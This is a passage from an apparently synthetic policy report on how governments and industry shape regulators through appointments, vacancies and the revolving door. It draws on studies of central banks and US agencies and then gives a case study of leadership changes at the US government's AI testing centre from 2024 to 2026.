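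The case was still pending in November 2026, when the two members' lawyer told the appeal court that Congress had shown it meant to block such firings by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting the clause (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Even if that argument succeeds despite *Slaughter*, only LeBlanc, whose term runs until 2028, would return, because Felten could have served only until January 2026. The board would still need two other members to make decisions.

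### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

The United States needed the votes of 47 other governments to remove Bustani. It disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court without any.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. It is supposed to have seven members, three of whom sit on each case. Each serves a four-year term and can serve a second. The WTO's members make the appointments by consensus, so one government can block an appointment by objecting.

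In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, because it disliked his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration stopped the WTO from replacing anyone whose term ended. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, too few to hear a new appeal. Her term ended a year later. The Biden administration kept up the block, and by the end of 2025 the United States had rejected more than 80 times a proposal, supported by about 130 WTO members, to start filling the seats.

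American officials of both parties argued that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that governments had never accepted. They also complained that it missed its 90-day deadline and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Other governments agreed with some of this and offered reforms. But the United States needed a deal less than they did, because failure to agree would leave no appeals court, and it preferred that to keeping the existing one.

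Under World Trade Organization rules, a panel's ruling doesn't take effect while an appeal is pending. The organisation's appeals court has no members, so a government that loses can avoid being bound by the ruling if it appeals. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same a month later, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

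The block has been less effective among governments that agreed to work around it. In 2020 the European Union, China and several others set up a separate arbitration system for appeals between themselves. The United States hasn't joined, so its disputes can still go unresolved.

An international AI regulator that appointed its judges or inspectors by consensus would have the same weakness. Any government with an AI company under investigation could stop the regulator by objecting to every candidate, if it was willing to accept the diplomatic consequences.

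### How often presidents leave posts vacant on purpose

Kinane tested whether American presidents use vacancies as the model suggests. She theorised that presidents put acting officials in powerful posts at agencies they want to expand, and leave powerful posts empty at agencies they want to shrink. For a 2019 draft of her article, she used official directories to record who held each Senate-confirmed post in the 15 executive departments every year from 1977 to 2015, which produced 10,331 observations. About 80 per cent of the posts had confirmed officials, 10 per cent had acting ones and 9 per cent were empty.

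She counted a president as wanting to expand an agency if the White House asked Congress to raise the agency's budget by more than inflation, and as wanting to shrink it if the White House asked for a cut. After allowing for other differences, the chance that a powerful post was held by an acting official was 8.3 per cent when the president wanted expansion and 7.3 per cent when the president wanted cuts. The difference fits her prediction but is small and only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Powerful posts were also slightly more likely to be empty under a president who wanted cuts (7.3 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent under one who wanted expansion), but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.54).

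Timing mattered far more. A post had a 21 per cent chance of being empty in a president's first year, compared with 6 per cent later on. Most of that gap probably comes from having to fill hundreds of posts at once.

Kinane also found that posts were no more likely to have confirmed officials when the president's party controlled the Senate, which Senate obstruction alone doesn't easily explain. Her evidence suggests that some vacancies are strategic, but not that most are. Budget requests are a rough guide to what a president wants from a particular post, and the data exclude independent commissions, where an empty seat can leave a board without a quorum.

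### What vacancies do to an agency's work

A vacancy helps a president who wants less regulation only if the agency does less without a confirmed head. Piper and Lewis looked for evidence of this in a 2020 survey that asked senior federal officials to rate their own agency's performance from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings of 76 agencies with the number of months each had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017.

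Each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. For a post vacant for all 42 months, the gap was 0.25 to 0.46 points, or roughly half to nearly one standard deviation. The number of leadership changes made no clear difference. Officials at agencies with long vacancies were also less likely to say that their agency was investing in its future, and they reported less support from congressional committees.

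Only 9 per cent of the officials invited completed the survey. It was also taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the vacancies or the poor performance came first. Presidents may find it harder to recruit people to run a failing agency. Piper and Lewis allowed for this by including 2014 ratings of each agency's workforce, and vacancies were still associated with worse performance. But they calculated that an unmeasured factor could make the result statistically insignificant by explaining only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance.

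Another weakness is that officials may rate their own agencies too favorably. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2026) instead used ratings from executives who work closely with an agency, and again found that agencies with more vacancies got lower scores.

### Telling strategy from delay

A vacancy is weak evidence that someone planned to leave the post empty, because vacancies are common. At any given time, 30 per cent or more of the leadership jobs in cabinet departments have no confirmed official, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). Slow confirmations explain some of these vacancies, and a shortage of qualified candidates may explain others.

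As an invented example, suppose presidents want 10 out of 100 agencies to do nothing. They deliberately leave the top post vacant for a year at six of those 10 (60 per cent), while 18 of the other 90 (20 per cent) have a year-long vacancy by accident. A year-long vacancy then has only a one in four chance of being deliberate.

Those odds also depend on whether the appointing authority created the vacancy, whether it has nominated anyone, and whether it turned down qualified people who were willing to serve. If a president fills similar posts quickly but leaves one empty, the vacancy is probably deliberate. The Appellate Body is the clearest case, because the United States openly blocked every attempt to fill its seats. The case of the privacy board is less certain, although the president created the vacancies that stopped it.

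CISA, the cybersecurity agency, had a nominee for much of its long vacancy. But a nomination is only limited evidence that a president is sincerely trying to fill a post, because a president who is happy with the acting head can nominate someone and let the Senate take as long as it likes.

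## What changes when an agency's head changes

Choosing, dismissing or not replacing an agency's head gives someone control only if the agency's behaviour depends on who the head is. Researchers have tested this at American and European regulators and at central banks. Most found that the head matters, but they had trouble separating the effect of a new head from the effect of whatever led to the appointment.

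### Why new heads get too much credit

Suppose an agency brings 100 cases a year against companies, and voters elect a president who wants fewer. The president cuts the agency's budget and appoints a new head, and the number falls to 70. The budget cut would have reduced it to 80 under any head. A comparison of the years before and after the appointment would attribute all 30 fewer cases to the new head, who accounts for only 10.

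Leaders are often replaced when policy was about to change anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the new head's effect with that of whatever else was changing policy. This is the selection problem. A scandal, for example, can end a head's career and also make the agency stricter under any successor. The comparison can also understate a new head's effect if staff hear that a lenient head is coming and start dropping cases months before she arrives.

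The best evidence would come from heads who leave for reasons unrelated to policy. A famous example is Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until he died in 1928. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who thought the United States might have ended the Depression in 1930 if Strong had stayed healthy for another year. His death wasn't a response to economic policy, so the case avoids the selection problem, but nobody can observe what he would have done.

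More recently, Jens Weidmann unexpectedly announced in 2021 that he would resign as president of Germany's central bank. He was known for wanting strict control of inflation and had a seat on the European Central Bank's governing council. According to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, Peter Tillmann and Moritz Grebe found in survey data that the news made people in Germany much less certain about future inflation. Their study measured people's expectations, so it doesn't show that losing one member of a large council changed the council's decisions.

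### Enforcement at American regulators

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven US agencies, such as inspections and enforcement actions, through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. They looked for shifts after politicians used tools including appointments, budgets, new laws and congressional hearings. All seven agencies responded to at least some of these tools, and appointments had the most effect. At five of the seven, output shifted immediately after the leadership changed. One of the five was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which earlier scholars had considered a captive of the railways.

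The timing makes this better evidence than a comparison of two presidencies. Budget cuts and new heads usually arrive in different months, so a sudden shift just after a new head arrives is hard to attribute to the budget. But several of the appointments came at the start of a presidency, when staff also learn what the White House wants. Counting actions also doesn't measure their quality, since an agency could carry out as many inspections as before but stop visiting the most dangerous sites.

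Wood had earlier studied the Environmental Protection Agency alone in a 1988 article, using monthly figures on air pollution monitoring and enforcement from 1977 to 1985. adambrown.info's summary of the article, *Wood*, reports that Reagan's efforts to weaken the agency reduced regulation for a while, but that the agency pushed back hard. Researchers know less about when such resistance succeeds. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* notes that little progress followed Wood and Waterman's call to study what helps or limits political control.

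An AI testing institute has far fewer staff and fewer established routines than the Environmental Protection Agency, so a new head could probably redirect it faster. The effect would also be harder to measure. If an institute published six reports one year and two the next, the cause could be the new head, a developer that stopped cooperating, or the departure of one senior scientist.

### Appointees and career managers

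Other researchers have studied how well agencies work under different kinds of heads. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded federal programmes with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis used these grades to compare programmes in bureaus run by political appointees with those in bureaus run by career civil servants.

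Programmes run by appointees got systematically lower grades than those run by career managers. Appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but neither was associated with better grades. Career managers had more experience in their own bureaus and stayed longer, and both were associated with better grades. Gallo and Lewis (2010), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, found that across 1,016 programmes, those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career staff.

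One weakness is that the White House did the grading. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites earlier findings that liberal agencies and programmes fared worse in these reviews. If Bush distrusted those agencies and so sent them more appointees, the appointees would look like poor managers even if they were good ones. Lewis also discusses in his web appendix the possibilities that presidents send appointees to programmes that are already failing and that some appointees want their programmes to fail.

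An appointee who deliberately makes a programme fail has done what the president wanted, but the programme gets a low grade for management. A captured agency could also earn a high grade by efficiently doing what the industry wants. The grades are therefore evidence about competence and only indirectly about control.

Lewis's finding that experience is useful is still relevant to AI. An institute founded in 2023 has no long-serving staff whom a government could promote to director. But the government can leave directors in place long enough to gain experience, instead of replacing them every few months.

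### Governors and inflation

Central banks provide the best evidence on leadership because most have a single governor, decades of records and an outcome, inflation, that statisticians measure every month. Politicians often want lower interest rates before an election, while a central bank is supposed to keep inflation down. If a government replaces an independent governor with a compliant one, inflation should eventually rise.

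*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and counts how often each bank changed governors. A governor's actual tenure could differ greatly from the term set by law. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

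Legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often. To keep a few extreme cases from dominating, Cukierman and colleagues converted each inflation rate *π* into

*D* = *π* / (1 + *π*)

so that inflation of 100 per cent becomes 0.5. In developing countries, one extra change of governor per year went with a *D* that was 0.28 higher. Take one country that replaces its governor every five years and another that does so every two years. The second has 0.3 more changes a year, so its *D* should be about 0.084 higher. If the first has inflation of 11 per cent (*D* = 0.10), the second would have about 23 per cent (*D* = 0.184).

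Frequent changes of central bank governor are a crude sign of political control. A governor who always obeys may stay for decades, and Cukierman and colleagues suspected that this explained the very low turnover in a few countries, including Iceland and the United Kingdom. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. The researchers found that turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation also predicted turnover. They concluded that each increased the other.

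Later studies found weaker evidence that turnover affects inflation. *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that inflation, elections and political instability all made a central bank governor more likely to be replaced. Once it accounted for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer had a statistically significant link to differences in inflation between countries. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already found that the link was often insignificant after controlling for other factors, and was significant only when the data included countries with high inflation.

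Turnover among central bank governors may predict inflation poorly because it counts routine retirements and purges alike. *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) separated governors who left early from those who finished their terms, and checked whether the successor was a government ally. Only early removals and replacements by allies raised inflation.

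Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, extended this approach to 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They read news reports from the time to decide whether politics had motivated the old governor's exit or the new one's appointment, and concluded that it had in 50 cases. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. The two groups of new governors had different backgrounds.

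| New governors who | After a politically motivated change | After a routine change |
|---|---|---|
| Had mainly worked in central banking | 32% | 56% |
| Had mainly worked in the private sector | 24% | 4% |
| Had a doctorate | 34% | 60% |
| Were promoted from within the bank | 30% | 52% |
| Had ever belonged to a political party | 50% | 18% |
| Held unorthodox views on monetary policy | 36% | 12% |

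To deal with selection, Bolhuis and colleagues accounted for how each economy was already developing and compared it with economies that hadn't just had such a change. After the announcement of a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and economic growth picked up for a time. The effects were larger when the new governor was unorthodox, for example willing to help finance the government. In those cases, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations rose about a percentage point more over the next two years than in comparable economies. They didn't rise after politically motivated appointments of orthodox governors.

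That difference suggests that both the political interference and the new governor's views matter. But Bolhuis and colleagues labelled governors as orthodox or unorthodox from news coverage of their whole time in office, so a governor may have been labelled unorthodox partly for letting inflation rise. They also had to infer politicians' motives from press reports. A government that installs an ally at the central bank may also loosen other policies at the same time, although they checked that expectations of looser budgets didn't explain their results.

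In 2018 Turkey's President Erdoğan issued a decree removing the governor's five-year term from the central bank law. He dismissed governors in 2019, 2020 and 2021 over interest rates, and average inflation rose from 14 per cent in 2017–18 to 63 per cent in 2022–23, according to EconoFact. Inflation also rose sharply in many other countries after the pandemic, so the dismissals can't account for the whole increase, but few of them came near 63 per cent.

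A central bank governor can change borrowing costs across an economy within weeks, while the head of an AI testing institute can't order anyone to do anything. A bad appointment at the institute would probably have a smaller effect, but it could go unnoticed for years because there is no monthly index of how dangerous AI models are.

### Nixon and Arthur Burns

A president can also try to change policy by pressuring a head who stays in office. Thomas Drechsel studied the best-known American case, in which President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burns was a friend of Nixon's and had worked for him in the White House. When Burns was sworn in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently agree with him.

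*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, 92 per cent of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because a president might call the chair to ask about a recession, Drechsel needed a period when the contact was mainly political. He chose the second half of 1971, when Nixon spoke with Fed chair Arthur Burns 34 times. Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's private diary both document heavy pressure during the campaign for re-election.

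Drechsel then used a statistical model of the whole period to estimate that ten extra contacts in a quarter, if political pressure caused them, raised prices by about 4 per cent after several years. At that rate, half of Nixon's 34 contacts would have raised prices by roughly 7 per cent (1.7 × 4). Drechsel found no clear gain in economic output, whereas Bolhuis and colleagues found that growth briefly rose after politically motivated changes of governor.

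The 7 per cent figure is uncertain. Drechsel's method assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, so only the later rise in prices counts as a finding. In his main estimate, a 68 per cent credible interval for the effect on prices lies above zero at several points in time, but economists usually want stronger evidence. An earlier version of the paper (2024) put the effect at more than 8 per cent. In slides discussing that version, Amy Handlan (2024) pointed to the many other shocks to the economy in the 1970s. Drechsel responded to this kind of concern by estimating the effects of a general inflationary shock in 1971, which raised prices only briefly, and by adding evidence from Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

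In his diary, Burns does not admit that he eased policy because of Nixon. The votes of the committee that sets interest rates are more suggestive. Between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than Burns got through. From the election until Nixon resigned, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy. Burns may have had his own reasons for wanting low rates in 1972, but other members tried to restrain him and mostly failed, even though he had only one vote.

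Historians can study Nixon's pressure because he taped his conversations and presidents keep detailed schedules, but a minister's phone call to the director of an AI institute might leave no such record.

### When legal independence makes politicians choose more carefully

A law that protects an agency from political orders could keep politics out of the choice of its head, or it could make politicians more determined to appoint someone loyal because they will have less influence over the agency after the appointment.

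In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop compared the legal independence of regulators in Western Europe with a measure of their actual independence based on how their chief executives were appointed. Agencies with more legal independence generally had more actual independence. The rule of law in a country and the number of political actors who could block a change also made a difference. The main weakness is that the measure uses appointments as a proxy for agencies' behaviour, so it could miss a chief executive who has no party ties but still does whatever the minister wants.

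*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the top jobs at agencies with more legal independence. Party ties don't prove that appointees followed party instructions once in office, and governments may have given more independence to agencies they already cared about controlling.

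Both studies could be right, each about a different stage. Suppose a minister appoints a party colleague to a protected post, and the colleague stays on after the minister's party loses the next election. The appointment was partisan, but the agency now has a head whom the new government didn't choose and can't easily remove.

Ioannidou and colleagues studied central banks and found something similar to Ennser-Jedenastik's result. They examined 317 governor appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, using the governors' ties to the government, press coverage and the views of 262 academic economists. Reforms meant to protect governors from political interference didn't lead to more independent appointments. Where the central bank could also set its own monetary policy, appointments after such reforms were more political. This was less true of countries joining the European Union or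 borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, perhaps because outsiders were watching.

Many of the economists were judging appointments made years earlier, and knowing how a governor turned out may have influenced their views. Ioannidou and colleagues also found that inflation was lower under more independent governors, but they warn that this may be because governments make more political appointments when inflation and debt are already high. To get better evidence of causation, they looked at government bond prices around the announcement of each new governor. Prices rose slightly more when the appointee was more independent, which suggests that investors expected the choice to matter.

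Researchers could try the same test with AI developers' share prices when a government names a new AI regulator. The effect might be too small to detect at a company like Google, which earns most of its money elsewhere.

Most AI oversight bodies now have few powers, so politicians have less reason to fight over who leads them. If a parliament gave one of these bodies the power to block a model's release and protected the body's head from dismissal, the governing party would have much more reason to appoint a loyalist. A law meant to make the body independent could therefore make the first appointment more partisan.

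### What the prospect of an industry job does

Regulators may also adjust their behaviour to suit a future employer. The two main hypotheses about the revolving door predict opposite behaviour. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. The human capital hypothesis is that they enforce the rules vigorously because employers want people who have proved they are good at the work.

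Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence of leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared how US examiners treated applications from firms that later hired them and from other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. Much of the leniency extended to other firms where they might have wanted to work, and it was strongest when firms were hiring. The patents also seemed lower in quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

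Examiners were more lenient in years when firms were hiring. That fits poorly with the explanation that an examiner approved a firm's patents and wanted to join it because they admired its work, although admiration can't be ruled out in every case.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite in securities enforcement. It tracked the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured the toughness of each case by factors such as the damages collected and whether the chief executive was a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher, as the human capital hypothesis predicts, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

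Talent could explain the overall result, since very good lawyers win more cases and get more job offers. The study also covers only cases that the commission brought, so it would miss any case where a lawyer helped a future employer's client by persuading colleagues not to sue.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators through public CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what should happen if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules and need it most when regulators are strict. They compared flows of workers across states and years, so they can't say how any particular regulator treated a bank that later hired them.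 If this explanation is right, regulators who hope to sell their knowledge of the rules also have a reason to make those rules complicated.

The results may differ because the officials' work is visible to different people. A firm that applies for patents knows which examiner approved them, but hardly anyone else pays attention. When a securities lawyer mishandles a big case, the judge sees it, and so do the law firms that might have hired her. Officials would probably be more tempted to be lenient when only the company can see it, and to show competence when their work is public.

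AI testing has features of both. A developer can see whether a government tester found a serious flaw in its model and may want to hire one who did, because its own safety team needs the same skills. But if the results stay confidential, the developer is also the only outsider who knows whether the tester later agreed to describe the flaw as minor. The lawyers in the securities study mostly moved to law firms that served many clients, while AI testers who want to keep working on the most capable models have only a few possible employers, mostly the companies whose models they test.

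All three studies mainly concern staff rather than agency heads. A head has more to offer a future employer, since one decision about which risks to test for can affect every developer, but also faces more scrutiny on leaving. The prospect of an industry job matters only if the head or staff member is willing to take one. A career scientist who plans to return to a university may not care what developers think of her, while her deputy may hope to join one of them next year.

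## Leadership of the US government's AI testing centre, 2024 to 2026

The US government's AI testing centre has had too few directors for the statistical tests that economists run on central banks. But its short history includes almost every step of the appointment cycle, and reporters covered most of the changes as they happened.

| Date | Change | Step used | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly becomes first director | Nomination | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo |
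| February 2025 | Kelly announces her departure | Replacement (no permanent successor at first) | Kelly, then the new administration |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI, with a new mission | None | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns is in and out within days | Nomination, then removal or a withdrawn offer | The White House or the Commerce Department |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall becomes director | Nomination | The Commerce Department |
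| July 2026 | Fall resigns | None known | Fall |
| July 2026 | Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Replacement | The Commerce Department |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | None | President Trump, through an order on terminology |

### Kelly's departure and a new mission

In early February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Kelly announced that she was leaving. The director of NIST, which houses the centre, had left a few weeks earlier. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) noted that neither body had a permanent head. The administration was also reportedly about to fire up to 500 probationary NIST employees, including most of the centre's staff.

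Nothing suggests that anyone forced Kelly out, and senior appointees often leave when the presidency changes party. But because she left, the new administration could choose a new director without dismissing her.

The institute continued, but in June 2025 Lutnick changed its name and role. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, he "re-established" it as CAISI. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Slides that NIST (2025) prepared for an advisory committee show that the institute has been industry's main contact point since this change.

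Lutnick changed the mandate itself, which no director could have done, and he didn't need Congress because no statute sets out the centre's duties.

### Two accounts of Burns's exit

Collin Burns was the centre's director for four days in April 2026, according to SAN. The Washington Post reported that the White House forced him out because of his past work at Anthropic.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a different account on 23 April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated this account in July.

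The two accounts differ on who made the decision and why, but their other details can be reconciled. Someone four days into a government job is probably still being onboarded, and the Commerce Department could have announced a decision that the White House had made.

The Post's version has more support. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report from June, also says the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he began leading the centre. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. The Daily Signal relied on unnamed sources and on the department, which had an interest in presenting the change as its own choice. The Daily Signal also corrected its story, which had originally said that Burns would leave the centre.

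No law protected Burns from dismissal, so the administration could drop him whichever account was right. If a law had protected the director, someone already serving could have challenged a dismissal in court, while a candidate who hadn't yet started would have had a much weaker case.

### The order to stop publishing

In early May the Commerce Department announced that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation. The Journal reported that White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down. The agreements seem to have continued, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies in July among those the centre worked with.

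In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Trump had just signed the order, which gave security agencies a role in assessing advanced AI models. The centre kept testing models for use inside government.

Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed with him because they had understood the order to mean that a new group would do work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

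The reported instruction covered the centre's model assessments in general, not just findings that the administration may have had a good reason to withhold. A detailed report on how well a model can hack, for example, could help attackers.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses. Lutnick, whose department contains the centre, only received a copy, so Budd seems to have thought the White House was making the decisions.

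AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* dates Congress's questions about the pause to August, but Budd had raised the matter about two months earlier. The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out an order, and it had gone on for five months when AP published its report on 8 November.

### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Fall was director when the halt began, but there is no sign that he requested it or could have prevented it. He also seems to have had little influence over the administration's biggest decisions about AI. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic had to take it offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these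 tests had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders who had influence with the president.

In *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, Johnson instead thought the White House had elevated the centre's work by July. Both views could be right if officials wanted the centre to run more tests but still made the decisions without it.

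Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had introduced him simply as the centre's next director. Raman, who took over NIST only on 30 June, had already been reviewing candidates, which suggests that the department expected Fall to go. The review doesn't show whether he wanted to leave, so his exit can't be counted as a removal. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but almost 16 weeks later it still hadn't done so.

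The centre's second name change had more to do with a government-wide order than with the centre itself. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September. The order didn't require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants.

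The change in who the centre answers to mattered more, and it began months before it became public. In about April, according to Reuters, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Burns left around the same time. Cairncross had therefore already been invited when he told the centre in June to stop publishing.

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House followed in October. The Information's source was a White House official. AP reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The shift towards the White House is fairly well supported, because both accounts describe it and they come from different kinds of source. Neither account shows that anyone at the White House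 has altered a finding.

### Why one decision can change the leadership

The law does not require a Senate vote on the director or give the post a fixed term or protection from dismissal, so an administration can replace the director without anyone else's consent. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at an AI company has to act on the centre's findings.

The centre is receiving a $10 million loan over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology, in addition to its usual $10 million from Congress. That brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million. A board inside the executive branch awards these loans, so the board, rather than Congress, allocated about a third of the centre's funding this year.

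The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee took up in June, would write the centre's current duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. A Commerce Secretary could no longer change the centre's mission alone, but the director would be just as easy to replace unless Congress added rules on appointment and dismissal.

### Conflict of interest, political control or disorder

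The administration had a legitimate reason to worry about Burns's conflict of interest, because Anthropic's competitors might not have trusted him even if he had been completely fair. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reported objection was only to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety months later, though a general rule against people from AI companies would have excluded him too. A director has more power than a deputy, and Burns's ties were more recent, which could justify treating the two men differently. Still, the feud with Anthropic probably played a part. A conflict of interest involving one company also can't explain why the centre stopped publishing assessments of any company's models.

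Political control explains more of what happened. Reporters have traced Burns's exit, the deleted announcement and the halt to publication to the White House, which has also gained direct access to the centre's staff. Elected officials are entitled to direct a government testing centre, and it is reasonable for them to want tighter control over information about hacking tools.

But the officials involved disagreed. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more when the government evaluated models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down.

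Some of the changes may have been due to ordinary disorder. NIST's slides from June 2025 named eight of the agency's leaders, seven of them in an acting role. In 2026 Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, although he didn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The administration also announced agreements and then deleted the announcement, which may mean only that it hadn't settled its policy.

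Disorder explains Fall's short tenure and the slow search for his successor well, but it doesn't explain as well why control kept moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. Most likely, officials who disagreed with one another competed over a centre that no law protected, and the ones closest to the president mostly won.

### What the centre could gain

The argument that closeness to the White House could bring the centre prominence is fairly strong. Fall ran the centre from within the Commerce Department, and the people who decided what to do about Mythos and Fable paid little attention to its tests. A director who reports to the president's advisers might at least be present for such decisions.

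Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Despite her second job, some of the institute's findings still reach the public through the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models.

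Additional funding is less certain, because the White House can request it but Congress decides. OpenAI has also asked for more, and a draft House bill would authorise $100 million, but neither had raised the centre's funding above the $10 million that AP reported in November. By then, the centre's closeness to the White House had not yet produced a permanent director or restarted publication.

### What evidence of capture would look like

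None of these events proves regulatory capture, which would require evidence that industry itself had turned the centre away from the public interest. The best-documented lobbying by a developer supported the centre. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, and in June publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since security agencies might delay its models for longer than a voluntary tester would. But selfish reasons wouldn't make OpenAI responsible for the halt to publication, which weakened the centre it was defending.

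Other developers may have gained from Burns's exit if they feared he would favour Anthropic. To show that they caused it, an investigator would need something like a message asking the White House to drop him, sent before it did so. Evidence that a company caused the halt to publication might be its request to withhold a particular report, or a draft that officials softened after it complained.

Investigators could also compare what American and British testers found in the same models. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, but none found by the American centre. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, and the Americans may have reported their findings privately, so the difference proves little by itself. But if the centre's files showed that its testers had found the same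 flaws, and that officials had kept the findings quiet at a developer's request, neither security policy nor disorder would be a convincing explanation.

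## How AI developers can influence who oversees them

A company can choose the private auditors it pays, but it rarely appoints the head of a public regulator. To affect that choice, it has to influence the president, minister or legislature that makes it. It may have trained most of the qualified candidates. It can also spend money on elections, rely on advisers who own stakes in the industry, object to a particular candidate, or offer officials the prospect of a job later.

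### Supplying the candidates

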